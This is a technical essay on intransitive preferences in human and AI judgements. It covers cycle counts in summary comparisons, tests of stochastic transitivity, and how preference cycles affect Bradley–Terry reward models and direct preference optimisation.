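In a second experiment, 15 preselected students compared college applicants on three scores. About 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive choice probabilities and 30% from Tversky's rule. None of the students had noticed the cycles. When shown them, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" but later called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

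Tversky also thought that how options are presented could affect whether people produce cycles. Seeing one option at a time makes people more likely to form an overall impression of each, which leads to a ranking, while comparing options criterion by criterion makes cycles more likely. He proved that adding up the advantages on three or more criteria guarantees transitivity only if each advantage counts in proportion to the size of the difference. The TL;DR annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before comparing them, which may have encouraged separate impressions and made this kind of cycle less likely.

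### Noisy or changing preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that much of this evidence fits people whose preferences are transitive but vary over time. They imagine a professor who can meet her student at three places, A, B and C, and always chooses the closest one available. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and the places rank differently by distance from each building. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her preferences are intransitive by Tversky's definition, even though her ranking on any one day is transitive.

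The Regenwetter team tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain people's choices. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so a mixture must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the professor, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has a left side of 1.1, which exceeds the limit even though their majority choices are transitive.

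When the team reanalysed Tversky's gambling data, six of the eight students exceeded at least one such limit, but only one by a statistically significant amount. They also repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students they had not preselected, which gave 54 sets of choices. Only two sets were significantly inconsistent with a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same person. In simulations, the test rejected the mixture model 77% of the time when the data came from randomly chosen alternatives to it, so a lack of statistical power is unlikely to explain the result.

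The team also blamed the forced choice between two gambles, because near-ties can produce cycles even in majority choices. If someone is completely indifferent between three options, asking each question more often leaves the chance of a cycle at 25%, because the majority of any odd number of coin tosses is equally likely to be heads or tails.

The team reanalysed 107 sets of group data, including May's. Only four were significantly inconsistent with a mixture of rankings, about as many as chance would produce. But this analysis used only the share of people who chose each option, so it cannot explain how 17 students each produced a cycle. They would have had to make errors or change their criteria between questions.

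Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects that the test can miss intransitive preferences and can also reject transitive ones. Someone who follows one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and a ranking the rest of the time will satisfy the limit, despite being intransitive two-thirds of the time. A person with one fixed ranking can exceed the limit by making more errors on one pair than on the others.

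Birnbaum asked each question twice per session over 30 sessions, to separate errors from changes in preference. He used gambles that two other researchers had designed to produce cycles. Most of his 22 participants made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing preferences.

Some people therefore seem to have stable cyclic preferences when an experiment is designed to produce them. Tversky's rule is probably not the usual reason, since Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted rules of this kind. Gambles differ on two clearly displayed features, while readers must judge a summary's accuracy and coverage for themselves. This leaves more room for conflicting criteria, but also for error.

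### Pooling annotators

The three rankings in the criteria example could also belong to three annotators. One cares only about coverage and ranks the summaries A, B, C. Another cares about accuracy and ranks them B, C, A, and the third cares about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described the paradox in 1785.

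Most TL;DR comparisons have only one label, so there is usually no majority vote. If a developer sends each pair to a randomly chosen annotator from this group, the annotator will prefer A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. The labels form this cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, so the recorded triple is cyclic with probability 9/27, or one time in three.

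This calculation allows the same annotator to receive more than one pair. If the developer instead gives each of the three annotators one pair, three of the six possible assignments produce a cycle, so the chance rises to one-half. If one annotator labels all three pairs, there is no cycle.

This group is an extreme case. If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, there are 6³ = 216 combinations, and the majority is cyclic in only 12 of them, or 5.6%. In those 12, the annotators hold either the three rankings above or their three reversals, one each. The rate is this low because the same three people judge every pair. If three new people judged each pair, the majorities would be independent coin tosses, and the rate would be 25%.

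Collecting one label per pair can also produce a cycle when the group's majority preference is transitive. Suppose 83% of a large pool of annotators rank the summaries A, B, C and 17% rank them C, B, A. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.17 × 0.83, or about 14%. The chance is the same if all annotators share one ranking but make an error on each pair 17% of the time.

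Several causes may overlap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to clean preference data, lists three settings where cycles commonly arise: near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several good answers, and groups of annotators who disagree with each other.

A language model that supplies preference labels may also behave like a group whose members rank the options differently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. No single ranking with random noise could explain the models' choices, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

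But the mixture can't be the full explanation. The choices of one model, Gemma 3 12B, failed the test even though a single ranking gave the best fit on three of the four tasks. Choices can also fail the test without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the test requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time, so a result of 75% would count against a single ranking.

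### Presentation order and changing criteria

The position of the summaries on the screen can create a cycle even if an annotator does not read them. An annotator who always picks the summary on the left will produce a cycle if the developer shows the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. If the last pair is shown as A–C, the same habit gives the ranking A, B, C. When the left-right order of each pair is random, this annotator produces a cycle 25% of the time, as often as someone who guesses.

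A weaker preference for the left side would mainly affect close pairs. The experiment by Zarei and colleagues showed that position can strongly affect AI judges. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that human annotators' judgements stayed stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. However, they were rating how similar two responses were, and position could matter more when people have to choose a winner.

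An annotator's criteria can also change between sessions. An annotator might focus on coverage one day, accuracy another and brevity on a third. If they judge each of the three pairs on a randomly chosen day, the labels form a cycle one time in three, just as they would with three annotators. If they judge all three pairs on the same day, there is no cycle.

The change can also happen within a session. Amidei gives the example of someone who prefers sentence A to B and B to C for grammar, but C to A for fluency. He does not count this as a true inconsistency and warns that transitivity is a poor test of annotators when the question is as broad as "overall quality". The warning applies to the TL;DR annotators, who had no fixed rule for combining their criteria.

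Statisticians often draw a similar distinction. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) does not treat scores that change over time as evidence of a cycle in a fixed set of preferences. The distinction matters to developers because showing all three pairs in one session would reduce cycles caused by changing criteria, but would not help with an annotator who always chooses the summary that wins on two of three criteria.

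### If the same annotator repeats the comparisons

A developer could look for the cause of a cycle by asking one annotator to judge all three pairs again, once in the same session and once some days later. The explanations predict different results, apart from occasional errors:

| Cause of the original cycle | Same session | Later session |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors or near-ties | Usually no cycle | Usually no cycle |
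| Fixed rule for conflicting criteria | Same cycle | Same cycle |
| Pooled annotators | The annotator's own ranking | The same ranking |
| Always choosing one side of the screen | Depends on the order shown | Depends on the order shown |
| Criteria that change between sessions | One ranking | Possibly another ranking |

Errors make these differences less clear, but they should still be visible over many triples. If the annotator has a true ranking and a 17% error rate, a triple that has formed a cycle once will form the same cycle again about 10% of the time. If the annotator's preferences are truly cyclic and the error rate is the same, the cycle will recur about 57% of the time.

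Swapping the left and right summaries in every pair would help identify position effects. An annotator who always chooses the left side would then produce the opposite cycle, while one who compares the summaries by a fixed rule would produce the same cycle again.

Birnbaum's method is a way to separate errors from changing preferences. He assumes that preferences do not change within a short session, so any reversal there comes from an error. If an annotator reverses 18% of their choices within a session, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate of 10%. A higher reversal rate between sessions suggests that the annotator's preferences have changed. For 21 of Birnbaum's 22 participants, reversals tended to be more common between sessions that were further apart.

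The method could be harder to use with summaries because annotators may remember the post and repeat their earlier answer, which would make an accidental cycle look stable. Tversky reduced this problem by mixing in irrelevant gambles, and his participants were not sure afterwards whether any pair had appeared twice. A developer could place comparisons from other posts between the repeats, although a post about a bride shopping for a wedding dress is easier to remember than a 9/24 chance of winning $4.50.

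## How cycles are counted and how common they are

The simplest measure of intransitivity is the share of triples that form a cycle. Five summaries of one post make 10 pairs and 10 triples. If an annotator has compared every pair, the number of cycles follows from how many comparisons each summary won. A transitive triple contains one summary that beats the other two, and a cycle contains none. A summary with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so with n summaries the number of cycles is

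T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Suppose every pair of five summaries is compared, and the summaries win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons. A summary with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so 6 + 3 = 9 of the ten triples have a clear winner. The remaining triple, made up of the three summaries with one win each, is a cycle. Longer cycles don't need a separate count, because when every pair has been compared, they always include three summaries that form a cycle.

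In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith rescaled this count into a coefficient of consistence, ζ. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use it to check language models that rank people for housing or emergency care. It compares the number of cycles with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible. Five summaries allow at most five cycles, so one cycle gives ζ = 0.8.

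ζ depends on the number of summaries as well as the share of triples that are cyclic. Three summaries form only one triple, so a single cycle lowers ζ to 0. With eight summaries, at most 20 of the 56 triples (36%) can be cyclic. This maximum falls towards 25% as the number of summaries grows, and 25% is also the average share from random guessing. An annotator who guesses therefore has an average ζ of 0.75 with three summaries, 0.5 with five and almost 0 with a hundred. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare between studies.

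For large sets, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of triples that form cycles. If an annotator makes random errors at rate e, this value equals (1 − 2e)², which is also the kappa between two such annotators. In the TL;DR data, the 14% of cycles expected from error alone corresponds to a ζ and a kappa of about 0.44.

A high ζ does not mean that a ranking is correct, or even stable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge who invents a new random ranking on each run and answers according to it, and so never produces a cycle. An annotator who always chooses the longer summary never produces one either.

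### Stochastic transitivity and the sum of log-odds

A cycle count treats every label as a firm preference. With many labels on each pair, a researcher can test the choice probabilities instead. Suppose people prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B, and at least as often as they prefer B to C. Tversky classified students as intransitive if they violated the weak condition.

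Bradley–Terry is stricter than either condition, because it fixes the third probability exactly. Under this model, the log-odds of A over B, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the score difference r_A − r_B. Adding the log-odds around the triangle gives

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Suppose people choose A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, so the log-odds of each choice are 0.8. If log-odds are differences between scores, people must choose A over C with log-odds of 1.6, or 83% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 instead of zero, and no scores can reproduce the three probabilities. The majority choices still match the ranking A, B, C.

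### The ranking part and the cyclic part

The sum of log-odds also splits a set of preferences into a part that a ranking explains and a cyclic part. Singh and Davidov describe this split for comparisons measured on a numerical scale, and the same algebra works for log-odds. With three summaries, the cyclic part of each step around the circle is a third of the sum, or 0.4 in the example. Subtracting it from each step leaves log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C, which fit a set of scores.

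The table keeps this ranking part fixed and varies the cyclic part.

| Cyclic part | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 0 | Bradley–Terry |
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% | 67% | 0.3 | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 0.4 | 69% | 69% | 60% | 1.2 | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| 1.0 | 80% | 80% | 45% | 3.0 | None: the majority choices form a cycle |

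A cycle appears only when the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring summaries, here 0.8. Preferences can therefore contradict Bradley–Terry well before they become circular. Singh and Davidov make this point in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) about their test of whether scores fit a set of comparisons. A failed test reveals a cyclic part, which makes intransitive preferences likely but does not prove them.

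The cyclic part has many more free numbers when there are more summaries. Sixteen summaries make 120 pairs. The ranking part has 15 free numbers, one fewer than the number of summaries, and the cyclic part has the other 105. Researchers cannot always trace the cyclic part to particular triples, because a cycle through B, C and D has the same effect as a combination of three cycles that each include A. Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of cycles that explains the data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a similar split into a model that predicts preferences.

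These tests need many labels. For the third row of the table, each of the three pairs would need about 38 labels before the sum of log-odds was likely to be two standard errors from zero. Even the TL;DR pairs that Gooding and Mansoor singled out for their many votes had only 22 each.

### Cycles in human judgements

The best counts of cycles in human judgements are for web documents. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021, first appeared in 2017), Hui and Berberich asked crowd workers which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. Workers compared every pair of the 12 documents for each of 12 queries. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers combined their answers by vote, using each worker's accuracy to break ties. When workers had to choose a winner, 96% of the triples of documents were transitive,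 with a range of 91% to 100% across queries.

Of the 2,640 triples, 97 (3.7%) were cycles. Random errors could explain all of them. The workers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, which implies that each worker made an error on about 15% of pairs if every pair was equally hard. A majority vote of three workers would then be wrong on 6% of pairs, and these errors alone would make 5.5% of triples cycles.

The documents were also easier to rank than summaries of a single post usually are. Hui and Berberich chose four documents from each of three relevance levels, so only 5% of triples had all three documents from the same level. A set of summaries sampled from one model would contain many more near-ties.

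Voting removes some errors, but it can also create Condorcet cycles, so measuring how often individuals contradict themselves requires one person to judge all three pairs. Hui and Berberich cite an experiment by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges did this for web documents. On average, 99% of their triples were transitive. The psychological experiments described earlier found far more intransitivity, but their designers had chosen the options to produce cycles.

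Hui and Berberich ran their experiment again with a third answer, that the two documents were equivalent. Workers chose it 39% of the time, and the share of transitive triples fell to 75%. The result depended on the number of ties:

| Ties in the triple | Transitive |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One | 90% |
| Two or three | 32% |

Most of the intransitive triples here are not cycles. If A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C, so a triple with exactly two ties is always intransitive. Of the 2,640 triples, 11 were cycles, compared with 97 when workers had to choose a winner. Allowing ties therefore made the judgements less transitive by the formal definition but removed almost 90% of the cycles.

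Amidei proposes using transitivity to measure a single annotator's consistency. The usual method is to repeat some comparisons later, which takes time and can make annotators tired or careless. He adapts kappa by replacing the agreement rate with the share of the annotator's triples that are transitive. The share expected by chance is 75% when the annotator must pick a winner and 48% when ties are allowed. He illustrates the method with invented answers and does not test it on real annotators.

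Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices because guessing already produces so many transitive triples. The main problem is that the score is imprecise. A TL;DR annotator with a 17% error rate would produce 86% transitive triples and score 0.44, but with 50 separate triples the standard error would be about 0.2. A test of that size could identify someone who guesses, but it could not reliably separate a good annotator from an average one.

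### What the TL;DR labels could reveal

A search of the literature found no published count of cycles in human comparisons of whole summaries. One reason is that most evaluations do not collect the comparisons needed to count them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that researchers mostly ask people to rate summaries on a scale, and next most often to rank them or compare them in pairs.

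SummEval has ratings from 1 to 5 for 16 summaries of each article. Ratings put summaries in order, possibly with ties, so neither one annotator's ratings nor the average of several can form a cycle. Taking a majority vote across three annotators' separate ratings could reveal Condorcet cycles, but it would not show whether one person's direct comparisons are circular.

Studies that collect comparisons often use them for purposes other than counting cycles. Zopf (2018), in *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences*, asked people to compare sentences and used the answers to estimate the quality of summaries. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), four people each completed 100 comparisons of medical summaries and a fifth completed 50. The researchers gave each summarisation system points based on the comparisons and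 ranked the systems by their totals. This method always produces a ranking, even when the comparisons contain cycles.

The released TL;DR records could fill part of this gap. A researcher would group them by post, match identical summaries and keep every triple with a label on all three pairs. The annotator identifiers would separate triples judged by one person from those shared among several. The confidence ratings would also help, because near-ties are unlikely to explain a cycle in which all three preferences are marked "definitely" better.

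Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of cycles among such complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples if the labelled pairs are chosen at random. OpenAI collected its comparisons in batches from changing sets of models, so this condition may not hold. If the complete triples contained more close pairs than the rest, the estimate would be too high.

With one label per pair, the cycle count could not separate labelling errors from circular preferences. Suppose that 5% of triples are truly circular for every annotator and that each label has a 17% chance of being wrong. The recorded cycle rate would be about 16%, compared with about 14% if all preferences were transitive. A sample of 1,000 separate triples has a standard error of about 1 point, so it might just be large enough to detect this difference if the 14% baseline were known exactly. But the baseline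 can shift by about 2 points depending on which pairs are hard.

With only one label per pair, a researcher also cannot estimate log-odds, test either form of stochastic transitivity or find the majority preference that defines a Condorcet cycle. OpenAI chose to cover more pairs instead of repeating labels, which was reasonable for training a reward model but makes the data poor evidence about individual cycles.

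### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

AI judges can compare every pair cheaply, so several counts of their cycles exist. Zarei and colleagues took 200 science articles that *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025 and had four open-weight models summarise each one. They kept every summary to about a tenth of the article's length because, without this limit, the longer summary had won 74% of decided comparisons.

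Each article has four summaries, which make four triples per article, or 800 in total. Four AI judges each compared every pair twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. The researchers kept a triple only if the judge chose the same winner both times on all three pairs. The table shows how many triples were left and how many of those were cycles when the judges had to choose a winner.

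| Judge | Article first: triples left | Cycles | Summaries first: triples left | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 117 | 0 | 274 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 321 | 0 | 161 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 315 | 1 | 127 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 352 | 6 | 365 | 4 |

The highest rate is 1.7%, for GPT-OSS-120b with the article first. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the surviving preferences are essentially transitive, but warn that the samples are too small for precise estimates. A true rate of about 2.5% could still produce no cycles in 117 triples.

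The filter removes many cycles. If a judge made independent errors on 17% of verdicts, 14% of its triples would be cycles without the filter. With it, both verdicts would be wrong on 4% of the surviving pairs, and about 4% of triples would be cycles. The filter probably also removes many of the close pairs that cause cycles. Zarei and colleagues found that summaries in the removed pairs were hardly more similar in wording than those in other pairs, but summaries with different wording can be equally good.

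Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, also counted cycles but do not describe such a filter. They used 30 SummEval articles with eight summaries each, which gives 56 triples per article, and asked four AI judges about coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. They asked each question three times. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge and the criterion.

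They stress that these averages hide a problem, since 33–67% of the articles had at least one cycle. This is less surprising given that each article has 56 triples. If cycles were spread at random, a rate of 2.2% would put at least one in about 70% of articles. Qwen-2.5-72B, the judge with that rate on coherence, had at least one cycle in 50% of articles.

Cycles cluster in some articles. Mistral-Small had the highest average rate on coherence, 4.1%, but half of its articles had no cycles. In its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, close to the maximum of 20, so ζ was 0.15. Llama-3.1-70B's rate was 3.3% on fluency and 0.8% on coherence. Gupta and Kumar note that SummEval's summaries are uniformly fluent, which would make many fluency comparisons near-ties.

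Cycle counts can help identify unreliable judges. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight open models compare all 16 SummEval summaries of each article and averaged each judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability without human labels. Judges with fewer cycles received higher reliability estimates (a correlation of 0.90), and these estimates also correlated with how well each judge's ranking matched human scores (0.72). With only eight judges, the second figure is imprecise. Qian and colleagues also warn that their method cannot detect a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long texts.

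Reported rates are higher for longer texts. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested AI judges on detailed answers to open-ended questions and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But they may have counted violations differently, since they call a triple "not testable" if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then complete a cycle.

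If the reported rates exclude every triple in which the first two choices had already ruled out a cycle, a judge that guessed would have a violation rate of 50%, not 25%. If the answers were also in random order, the reported rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. These would be close to the SummEval rates, so the longer texts may not have caused many more cycles.

Preferences can contain few cycles and still not fit any ranking. In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues used a test based on strong stochastic transitivity to rule out a single noisy ranking for the choices of seven models. They measured how far each triple fell short of the condition and compared the average shortfall with that in choices simulated from a single noisy ranking. With the prompt and presentation order fixed, the typical excess over the simulations ranged from almost nothing to about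 9 percentage points.

Some of these violations were true cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. The test does not give a cycle rate, and none of the tasks involved summaries.

### Why AI rates cannot stand in for human ones

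An AI judge can produce few cycles because it follows a simple rule that readers would reject. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), researchers rewrote the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the AI judge's choice in about 35% of comparisons on average. A judge that always preferred the more assertive response would rank responses by assertiveness and produce no cycles, but this would not show that people's preferences are transitive.

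People often choose differently when they repeat a comparison days later, whereas a language model often gives the same answer when it is given the same prompt again. Researchers can reduce the model's remaining random error by running the prompt several times and taking the majority answer, but this does little to reduce a bias towards one position.

Each of these AI rates also describes a single judge, while a triple in the TL;DR data may combine labels from three annotators, whose different priorities can create further cycles. The closest AI equivalent would assign each pair to a randomly chosen model, but the models would still have to disagree in ways that resemble human disagreement. A fair comparison would require people and models to judge the same triples, with the same rules for ties and presentation order.

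## What a cycle does to a reward model and to direct preference optimisation

Suppose each pair of three summaries has one label, and the labels form a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. If nothing else in the data separates the summaries, training gives them equal scores, as though annotators had no preference among them.

### How the labels cancel out

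Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the probability the model gave to the loser. When all three scores are equal, that probability is 50% for every pair. A's win over B pushes A's score up by 0.5, and A's loss to C pushes it down by 0.5. The same holds for B and C, so the gradients cancel and the scores don't change.

Equal scores also give the lowest loss. The gaps r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one goes against its label. A gap in the wrong direction raises the loss by more than the gaps in the right direction lower it. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, the losses on the three labels are 0.31, 0.31 and 2.13, an average of 0.92. With equal scores, each loss is log 2, or 0.69, the same as for a model that gives each option a probability of one half.

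In practice, a reward model will already have learned from other posts which features annotators like, so its scores for the three summaries will usually differ. Training on the cycle then pulls the scores together. If A, B and C score 1, 0 and −1, the net push is 0.61 down on A, 0.61 up on C and zero on B.

Few TL;DR summaries appear in enough comparisons to form a complete cycle, but labels on different posts can conflict in the same way. Annotators might choose an accurate summary over a short one on one post, a short summary over a thorough one on another, and a thorough summary over an accurate one on a third. If the reward model distinguishes only these three types, the three labels cancel out as they would on a single post.

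### Ford's condition

If the third label favours A over C instead, the labels match the ranking A, B, C, and widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give an average loss of 0.25, and scores of 5, 0 and −5 give 0.004. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the fitted gaps grow without bound.

The two cases are separated by a condition that *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957). For every division of the summaries into two groups, at least one summary in each group must have beaten a summary in the other. Bradley–Terry has a finite best fit, unique up to a constant, only if the labels meet this condition. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes it as a network of wins with a path from every summary to every other.

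The cycle meets Ford's condition, but the ranking does not because no summary has beaten A. With one label per pair, any set of summaries that meets the condition must contain a cycle, so a cycle can act as a regulariser by keeping the scores finite.

The effect is limited to the summaries in the cycle. If a fourth summary, D, loses to A, B and C, the first three still get equal scores, but D's score falls without limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that some fitted probabilities reach 1 in cases like this.

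This regularisation is useful if the three summaries are about equally good. If a single wrong label caused the cycle, the regularisation removes a real difference in quality from the scores. A developer can also keep the gaps finite without contradictory labels, by stopping training early or penalising large scores.

### A cycle with unequal majorities

When each pair has many labels, the cancellation is usually only partial. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time, and the developer samples each pair equally often.

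At the lowest loss, the net push on each summary is zero. This means that the wins the model predicts for a summary must add up to the wins it actually had. A's observed win rates of 90% against B and 40% against C add up to 1.3. The total is 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B. C wins exactly half of its comparisons, so its score lies midway between the others. If d is the gap between neighbouring scores,

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.3,

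which gives d ≈ 0.42. A therefore leads C by 0.42 and B by 0.83.

| Preference | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The reward model understates the strong preference and reverses the other two. If it always predicts that the higher-scoring summary wins, it matches 57% of the labels. The rankings A > B > C and C > A > B would each match 63%, and a model that could represent the cycle would match 70%. Training does not produce either of the more accurate rankings because the loss depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on which summary wins.

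The average loss is 0.65 per label, compared with 0.56 for a model that could predict each pair separately. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels would remove this difference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the unavoidable part of the loss depends on the sum of the log-odds around each triangle of responses. For three equally sampled summaries, their upper bound on this part works out at S²/72, where S is the sum. Here S is 3.0, so the bound is about 0.13, and the actual difference is just under 0.10.

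They also prove a lower bound, which is above zero whenever the sum is not zero. It applies if the true and predicted probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Their theory excludes unanimous preferences, for which the log-odds are infinite.

The fitted scores also differ from the ranking part of the preferences, which puts A ahead of C by 0.60 and ahead of B by 1.19. The ranking part comes from averaging log-odds, so the 90% preference has a large influence, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss matches total wins.

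### Average win rates and the Borda count

The reward model ranks A first, then C, then B, which matches their average win rates of 65%, 50% and 35%. Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) established that preference learning ranks summaries by Borda count, which is each summary's total wins against the others. A summary with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, and so a higher total of predicted wins. At the lowest loss, predicted totals equal observed totals, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by observed wins. The argument requires equal sampling of all pairs and a reward model that can give any summary any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points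 out that a reward model that is linear in its features cannot implement the Borda count.

If training maximises the score without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the summariser will always choose the option with the highest Borda count, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. In the example, it always picks A, although annotators prefer C to A 60% of the time. The Nash policy, a mixture that no other mixture beats more than half the time, would choose C two-thirds of the time.

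A penalty makes the choice less extreme. Suppose the starting model gives the three summaries equal probability. With β = 1, the trained summariser chooses A 48% of the time, C 31% and B 21%. Annotators would prefer C to its output 53% of the time. With β = 0.1, the summariser chooses A 98% of the time.

A is still a reasonable choice for some purposes, because it beats a randomly chosen alternative more often than B or C does and its only loss is fairly close. But it is the wrong choice for a developer who wants a summary that no other would beat in a vote.

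The same problem can occur without a cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue only 6, so a reward model trained on all the comparisons would give red the highest score.

Average win rates also do not measure how strong each person's preference is. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example in which preference learning puts too little weight on a minority of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid. Similarly, a summary could omit a fact that a few readers depend on because the majority mildly prefers a shorter text.

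### The effect of which pairs the developer samples

If preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, comparing one pair more often makes its estimate more precise but does not change the scores that training aims for. If preferences form a cycle, comparing one pair more often can change how the scores rank the summaries. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training minimises an average mismatch between observed and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

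Suppose that annotators always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but the developer collects three labels on the first pair and one on each of the others. C has one win and one loss, so its score is again midway. A has three wins, so the gap d must satisfy

3σ(2d) + σ(d) = 3,

which gives d ≈ 0.64. A leads C by 0.64, and C leads B by 0.64. The model predicts A over B with a probability of 78%, but it also predicts A over C and C over B at 65% each, against unanimous labels.

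The order changes with the pair that has extra labels:

| Pair with three labels | Order of scores |
|---|---|
| A over B | A, C, B |
| B over C | B, A, C |
| C over A | C, B, A |

A can therefore move from first place to last without any annotator changing their mind. In the earlier example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, C would overtake A if the developer compared A and C more than 2.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

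Adding near-copies of a summary has a similar effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose the developer adds four near-copies of C to the same example, annotators are evenly split between C and each copy, and all pairs are sampled equally. B's average win rate rises to 52%, compared with 50% for C and its copies, and 48% for A. The reward model now scores B highest, although annotators choose A over B 90% of the time.

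Both effects could matter for the TL;DR data because its mix of comparisons was unplanned and many pairs contain similar summaries from the same model. If annotators' preferences contain cycles, the reward model's ranking partly reflects which summaries OpenAI happened to compare.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO fits the same loss with implicit scores, β log(π/π_ref), in place of the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the Bradley–Terry model, but its link to reward modelling holds even when preferences do not fit that model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO leads to the same summariser as a reward model followed by fully optimised reinforcement learning whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum. The results for cycles therefore also apply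 to DPO.

With one label per pair in a cycle, the three implicit scores are equal at the best fit. For any two of the summaries, this means

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x).

If the starting model made A twice as probable as B, the trained model does too. DPO starts with all implicit scores at zero, so the gradients from the three labels cancel from the first step if the labels are in the same batch. The relative probabilities of the three summaries still come from the starting model and may have nothing to do with the annotators' judgements.

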